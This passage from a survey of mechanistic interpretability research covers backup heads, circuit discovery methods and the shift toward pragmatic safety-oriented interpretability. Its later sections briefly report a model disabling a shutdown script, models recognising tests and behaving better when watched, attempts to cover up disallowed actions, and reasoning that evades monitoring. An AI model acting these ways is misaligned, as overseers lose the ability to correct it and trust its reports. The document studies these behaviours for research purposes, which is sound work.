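Suppose a logit is 10, a head contributes 0.5 to it, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by $0.2-0.51=-0.31$, so rescaling alone hides 0.19 of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair. The distortion should be smaller for a logit difference, since the same rescaling would add only about 0.07 to GPT-2 small's average difference of 3.56 on the names task. Another part of the repair comes from a small number of MLP neurons, varying from prompt to prompt, that normally erase some of what earlier components wrote.

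Copy suppression also contributes to self-repair. If the name movers no longer predict "Mary", head 10.7 has less to suppress, so it stops lowering that logit. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in this task to the two negative name movers. Head 10.7 looks like a backup after the ablation, but copy suppression alone explains its behavior. Other heads actually begin to copy the name, and labeling them all "backups" would hide this difference.

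### Scoring components in groups

Philosophers of causation use a standard example to show the problem that backups create. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so her throw seems to make no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws, which fits the intuition that her throw broke it.

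Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, apply this idea to patching. Let $Y$ be the logit difference on the clean prompt. They replace a set of heads $M$ with their outputs from a counterfactual prompt and hold some later components $W$ at their clean values, so that $W$ cannot compensate:

$$\text{effect}=Y_{\text{clean}}-Y(M\text{ replaced},\ W\text{ held fixed})$$

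When nothing was held fixed, the backup name movers in GPT-2 small scored 0.74 and the name movers scored 0.14. When the scores were averaged over different choices of $M$ and $W$, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups scored 0.60.

There are far too many sets of heads to test them all. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' program, JuntaLearner, gives each head an adjustable score and draws sets to test, choosing high-scoring heads more often. When replacing the heads in a set does a lot of damage, the program raises their scores. It starts with large sets, which can reveal heads that matter only in combination, and moves to smaller ones to distinguish between their members.

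They compared the method with others on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the table, necessity is the damage to a task from patching its circuit, and specificity is that damage minus the average damage to other tasks. All scores have a maximum of 1 and give more weight to small circuits.

| Method | Necessity | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and score | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
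| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The first row makes JuntaLearner look better than it is, because the researchers used the scores in the table to choose those settings. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner did barely better than patching heads one at a time. Its clearest advantage is speed on large models. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, it took about 15 minutes, while single-head patching took 97.

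Starting with large sets improved all three scores on every model. Holding later heads fixed lowered all three on GPT-2 and Llama, while on Qwen3 it improved specificity but lowered the other two. This is surprising given the name mover example. Holding a backup head fixed may add little because patching a head together with its backup can reveal the same interaction.

### Circuits that depend on the examples

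Analysts usually average scores over many prompts before choosing a circuit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) instead extracted a circuit for each prompt, using 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks in five models. Each prompt's circuit consisted of the top 10% of units, and each task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of its prompts' circuits.

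They then measured how much of each prompt's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. They also compared how much ablating a task's own circuit damaged that task with how much ablating the other tasks' circuits did. The table gives their results with EAP-IG.

| Unit | Typical share of a prompt's circuit that recurs | Extra loss of accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
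| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits of whole components were consistent across prompts, but ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task, but few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. In Gemma-2 2B, circuits of sparse dictionary features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

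The choice of method affected which circuit was found more than the choice of task did. When circuits were made of whole components, those that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, where 1 means identical. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23.

MLP layers account for much of the overlap between tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six task circuits. Of these, 14 were MLP layers and three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the first token. The size of the circuits also made overlap hard to avoid in some models. In Gemma-2 2B, a circuit contained a tenth of the model's 234 components, or about 23. MLP layers made up more than 90% of the circuits EAP-IG found. The model has only 26 MLP layers, so any two of these circuits had to share most of their components.

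Li and Subramani argue that studies like the one by Merullo and colleagues can't show whether two tasks share components because they share an algorithm or because every task needs those components. This is a fair objection to counting shared heads, but it is weaker against the experiment in which Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads, since that tested a specific prediction about how the heads interact. Merullo and colleagues also compared only attention heads, so the MLP layers that make unrelated circuits look alike did not inflate their 78% overlap. Li and Subramani also suggest that general-purpose parts may help models handle new situations. If so, the shared components deserve study themselves.

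Averaging over prompts can also merge two mechanisms into one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept 5% of the edges.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
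|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed prompts looks excellent on both tasks, but 15% of its edges appear only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit, and 28% in both. Someone who treated it as one algorithm would be looking for a common purpose in parts that never work together.

The same thing could happen unnoticed within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks, for example with three people instead of two or with a passive sentence. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants, covering 136 pairs across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit did. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in seven neither did. Some of these failures may be minor, because any shortfall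 larger than the expected noise counted as a failure, but others were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Rai and colleagues address this by sorting the prompts before looking for a circuit. They record which edges matter for each prompt, compress each record to 20 numbers, and group similar prompts with k-means. Any existing search method can then find a separate circuit for each group. When the prompts came from different tasks, each group contained prompts from only one task. The method also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither variant's circuit worked on the other. In the other pairs, its groups were not consistently better than random ones. For these tests within one task, the researchers specified the number of groups,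 which they wouldn't know for a new task. They treat the groups as hypotheses to investigate, which seems right given these results.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

Even when the prompts are fixed, more than one explanation can score perfectly on every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used a network so small that they could list a vast number of candidate explanations. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes the exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

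They first ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that gave all the right answers. For each one, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates. An invented neuron illustrates how the interpretations multiply:

| Inputs | Activation | As "or" (above 0.3) | As "and" (above 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
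| 1, 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

Both readings fit the activations, and nothing in the neuron determines which threshold is right. The 85 subnetworks had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. Méloux and colleagues also tried starting from an algorithm and looking for a place in the network that matched it under interchange interventions. They tested only two algorithms, and both matched perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

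As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. This gives some reason to hope that the problem is milder in language models, which learn an enormous number of tasks, but nobody can list all the candidates in a large model to find out.

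Uniqueness may not matter to someone who wants to predict or control a model, since they can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably. Méloux and colleagues take this position seriously. It is less satisfactory when two explanations agree on every tested input but disagree on others. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't resolve this, because several were equally simple, and a difference of one node is a weak reason to reject a different algorithm.

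*All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports a similar result in GPT-2. The researchers trained a mask to find a set of edges that does the Mary and John task when all other edges are set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, yet both produced the right name every time. The researchers argue that backup heads can't explain this, because backups become active only after an ablation, whereas these subgraphs coexist in the intact model.

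The experiment shows that each subgraph is sufficient when the rest of the model is off, but it is less certain whether the model normally uses both. Removing the first subgraph reduced accuracy to 46.2%, so the second could not do the task by itself in those conditions, even though about 93% of its edges remained. The shared edges may be essential to the second subgraph, or other parts of the model may interfere with it.

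The researchers also found a subgraph of only three edges that does the task. A path of three edges passes through only two components, but the published explanation needs at least three heads in sequence (a duplicate-token or induction head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover), so the subgraph must work in some other way. GPT-2 might not use it at all, because flexible mask searches can construct a solution that the original model doesn't use, as Conmy and colleagues found with shuffled weights. The result still shows that accuracy on the task is far too weak a test to identify a unique circuit.

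### Neurons or features

Whether a component has one role also depends on how finely the analyst divides the model. A whole MLP layer does many things, and a single neuron does fewer but may still respond to unrelated concepts. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and car fronts. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons. If so, the right units to analyze would be directions learned by a sparse dictionary rather than single neurons.

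*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons did not test neurons fairly. Those comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output vector, where the neurons' activations are already mixed together. The non-linear function acts on each activation separately, so there is much more reason to expect meaningful units before the mixing than after it.

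A test of this in Llama 3.1 8B used subject–verb agreement, with sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers", which should continue with "like" and not "likes". Using activations instead of output coordinates made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Switching from integrated gradients to RelP closed the remaining gap between these circuits and those built from dictionary features. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating them removed nearly all of it.

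Neurons also have practical advantages. They are part of the model, so using them introduces no reconstruction error that would leave gaps in the explanation. A dictionary can split one concept into several features, or a specific feature can take over some of the cases that a general one should cover. A dictionary also has to be trained, and studying how a model changes during training would require more dictionary training at each stage.

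A small circuit doesn't prove that each neuron in it has one meaning. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, so a neuron could have a different job for each sign. Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still mean different things in different texts, which would matter little for an explanation of one prompt but would undermine a label meant to apply everywhere.

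Li and Subramani's results are the main reason for caution, because so few neurons recurred across prompts. In the names task, ablating the neurons that did recur didn't even lower accuracy. But their circuits were far larger than Arora and colleagues'. The smallest they tried contained 1% of a model's neurons, or at least 2,000, and most of those may have little effect on the answer. The same 200 neurons could recur in every prompt and still be a small part of such a circuit. Arora and colleagues chose their neurons by averaging over 300 pairs of sentences with the same structure, which favours neurons that recur. Measuring how often those 200 neurons matter in other kinds of agreement sentences would help show which result is more typical.

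## What the explanations are used for, and whether they are worth the effort

Someone who wants to know why a model gives dangerous answers may need to understand only the part of the mechanism that makes those answers dangerous, not the complete circuit. Researchers have tried this narrower approach on at least two safety problems, and in both cases a simpler method might have achieved much of the same result.

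### Harmful medical advice

In 2025, researchers at Transluce reported a prompt that sometimes led Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful medical advice. They tried 150 variants with similar meanings, and the share of harmful answers ranged from 0 to 88.5%. Arora and colleagues ran ADAG, their system for grouping and describing neurons, on all the variants to form 20 groups. They then set each group's activations to zero or doubled them on the original prompt, and collected 50 answers each time. Another language model judged whether the answers were harmful and whether they were coherent.

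Without any intervention, 28% of the answers were harmful. The original researchers reported 5.5% for the same prompt with a different judge, so the absolute rates mean little, but changes measured with the same judge are more informative. The table gives the correlation, across the variants, between a group's measured contribution and the rate of harmful answers.

| ADAG's label | Neurons | Correlation | Harmful with group off | Harmful with group doubled |
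|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 0.24 | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups behave as their correlations suggest. One responds to the word for the medicine and seems to push the model toward a safe reply. The other responds to a word the user uses to disparage earlier advice. Switching off 13 neurons tripled the rate of harmful answers, but it also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%.

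The labels are less reliable than these two results suggest. "Pills safety redirect" and "medication safety deflection" sound like the same safeguard, and both groups contributed more in variants that produced fewer harmful answers. Switching off the first group made harmful answers far more common, but switching off the second eliminated them, which is the opposite of what an auditor who trusted its label would have expected.

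Rewording the prompt had already moved the harmful rate across nearly the same range as steering did, without any access to the model's internals. ADAG also needed the reworded prompts as input. Deleting words one at a time could have shown which ones were responsible. ADAG adds a small set of neurons to monitor or adjust. That would be valuable if the same neurons mattered for other dangerous requests, but the steering test covered only one prompt. It would also help to know whether a steering vector, computed from the difference in activations between safe and harmful cases, works as well as the groups.

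### Wrong answers under signs of harmful intent

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a similar problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly answered all 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. When a statement before the question suggested that the user would use the answer to cause harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model wasn't reliably choosing the wrong option. The researchers present the work as preliminary.

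They considered three explanations. The harmful context might change which answer the model represents as correct. The model might select the right answer and reverse it in a late layer. Or something might keep the attention heads that normally select the answer from attending to the right one.

A feature for correct answers was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, which counts against the first explanation. If a late layer had reversed the choice, the heads would still have attended mostly to the right option. Often they didn't, which left interference with attention as the remaining explanation.

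Ordinary attribution graphs can't show such interference because they hold attention patterns fixed. The researchers instead looked at how pairs of features affect a head's attention score. Suppose the residual stream at each position is roughly a sum of feature directions $d_p$, with activations $a_p$. The score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ then becomes

$$s_{ij}\approx\sum_{p,q}a_p(i)\,a_q(j)\;d_p^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,d_q$$

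Each term is the contribution of a pair of features, one at the attending position and one at the attended position. Normally, a feature for needing a multiple-choice answer pairs with the correct-answer feature and raises the score. In the harmful context, a "refuse and redirect" feature, which is active when Claude turns down a harmful request and offers an alternative, also pairs with features that detect harm, and this second pairing lowers the score. In an invented example, the right option gains 3 from the first pairing and loses 2.5 to the second, while the wrong option gains 1 and loses nothing. The head would then attend more to the wrong option.

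Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing only its effect on the queries of some middle-layer heads gave the same result, which is good evidence that the feature acts through attention. The evidence for the harm-detection feature is more mixed. Suppressing it on the right option didn't consistently help, but amplifying it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suggest that the model's assessment of harm may be spread over many layers.

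Running the questions with and without the statement would have been enough to reveal the drop in accuracy. A probe might have shown that the model still represented the right answer, and a steering vector computed from the paired prompts might have restored it. Neither would have distinguished a late reversal from a failure of attention, so the circuit analysis provided information that the simpler methods probably couldn't.

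The explanation also led the researchers to search for other features that interact with "refuse and redirect" in the same heads. They found one for users listing medical symptoms, a situation in which Claude usually sends people to a doctor. Anthropic reports that similar interactions play at least some part in that behaviour. A steering vector that only fixed the multiple-choice answers would not have given the researchers a reason for this search.

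### Google DeepMind's case for simpler methods

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had turned away from complete reverse-engineering. Several of its members helped develop circuit analysis, among them Neel Nanda, who proposed attribution patching, and Arthur Conmy, who worked on ACDC. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers start from a safety problem, find a task on current models that measures progress on it, and then try the simplest methods first. These include changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, training a probe and adding a steering vector.

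This is partly because the team was disappointed with sparse dictionaries. It spent much of 2024 on them and improved how accurately they reconstruct activations, but could not say how useful a given improvement was. The remaining reconstruction error shows no sign of disappearing. Self-repair makes interventions hard to interpret, and modern models often act through long reasoning and many tool calls, which are much more complicated than completing one sentence. These models also show behaviour that is worth studying directly, such as recognizing that they are being tested.

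The team's main example comes from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found no misaligned behaviour because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Jack Lindsey's team took the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse dictionary features did not beat this simple method.

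In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that sparse dictionaries work well when researchers don't know what is happening in a model and need hypotheses, but that probes and steering vectors work better when they already know which concept they want to detect or change.

Sometimes even those are unnecessary. In another investigation by the team, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

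Google DeepMind claims only that an additional researcher would probably achieve more with the other approach, not that reverse-engineering is useless or should stop. The weakness of that other approach is that a score can improve for the wrong reason. Subtracting a vector might make a model misbehave through some side effect, and the team calls ruling this out a core difficulty. The blogger Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. The team answers that understanding can be the task. For example, researchers can train a hidden goal into a model and see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it.

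The strongest evidence against this position would be a series of safety problems on which circuit explanations succeeded and simple methods, fairly tested, failed. The multiple-choice study may be one example, but nobody has reported trying a steering vector on it.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) directly compares individual neurons with other methods. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons without labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. These results mostly fit Nanda's distinction, since the neurons helped when the target was unknown, but when it was known they usually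 detected it less well than trained classifiers. The results don't show that connecting the neurons into a circuit would add anything.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, announced a similar shift on December 3, 2026. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing how models process information at other levels of abstraction.

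One reason is that Anthropic has incidents to explain, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Another is that written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

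This trend weakens one of the simple methods that Google DeepMind recommends, because reading a model's reasoning helps only if it includes the relevant steps. The trend strengthens the case for looking inside models, but not necessarily for analyzing circuits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that explains activations rather than components. One copy of a model turns an activation vector into a written description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the vector from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model apparently took a situation for a test but did not write this down.

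Such descriptions are quick to read, but training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithfulness to the model's computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods. Anthropic's new priorities would look mistaken if such tools repeatedly missed misbehaviour, or identified the wrong cause, where tracing the mechanism gave the right answer. A few successful audits can't rule that out, because an auditor doesn't know what the tools failed to find.

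### If agents do the work

Critics of reverse-engineering object partly to the effort it takes, which automation could reduce. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers can now study a network's own neurons and circuits directly and have agents run large-scale experiments to test the explanations. If most neurons have one main function, as Cammarata believes, researchers don't need to train a second model to separate the neurons' functions first.

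An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 rated about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The models and tools have changed since then, and Cammarata warns that the new estimate of roughly 90% depends on the chosen thresholds. The work has also attracted commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, Cammarata's employer.

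Checking the explanations may cost far more than producing them. HyVE costs $1.76 per circuit, so a thousand explanations would cost $1,760. Bai and colleagues' experts spent 2.2 hours on each project, and at that rate checking a thousand explanations would take 2,200 hours of expert time, though automatic audits could reduce this.

Automation also reduces the work that the alternatives to circuit analysis require. An agent that can patch attention heads can also reword prompts and train probes, and Google DeepMind counts investigations run by agents among the successes of partial understanding. Automation therefore strengthens the case for circuit analysis only if researchers can use circuits to answer questions that they can't answer with the easier methods.

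Cammarata's position can be tested. It would be in doubt if independent researchers could not reproduce the 90% estimate, or if the neurons' labels failed to predict their effects in new text. It could also fail in a subtler way, if nearly every neuron had a clear label but nobody could use the labels to predict what the whole model would do.

### Explanations for people outside the field

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, January 2026) sets out an agenda at Oxford for making explanations useful to people who know nothing about neural networks. The proposed system doesn't exist yet. In the main example, a doctor asks why a model suggested iron deficiency, and the system explains that the model linked the patient's fatigue to a condition common in that age group. The doctor knows this assumption is wrong for the patient and says so. An agent then finds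 the components responsible, compares several ways of changing them, makes a permanent correction and checks for side effects.

Eight research questions cover the steps from the doctor's question to the verified correction. Barez would judge explanations by whether they help experts catch errors and make decisions faster, and corrections by whether they fix the problem. An explanation that persuades a doctor to trust a wrong answer would count as a failure. This standard is more demanding than agreement with a published circuit, and it can be applied even if there is no single correct explanation.

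The agenda depends on the assumption that tracing the mechanism gives experts something they couldn't get from the model's answer and a few follow-up questions. A trial could compare doctors who receive these explanations with doctors who receive only the model's own account of its reasoning. If both groups caught the same number of errors, the extra work would be hard to justify. Barez also expects targeted corrections to need fewer examples than ordinary fine-tuning. Researchers could test this by giving both methods the same corrections.

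A mistaken correction can do more harm if it is permanent, as in another of Barez's examples. A patient has a cough and feels out of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The system's explanation is that the model gave too little weight to the flight and overlooked jet lag, which the agenda gives as the more probable diagnosis. But jet lag doesn't normally cause breathlessness, and a doctor would also want to rule out a blood clot in the lung, which can follow a long flight. Even if the explanation describes the model's computation perfectly, the correction could make the model's advice to later patients more dangerous.
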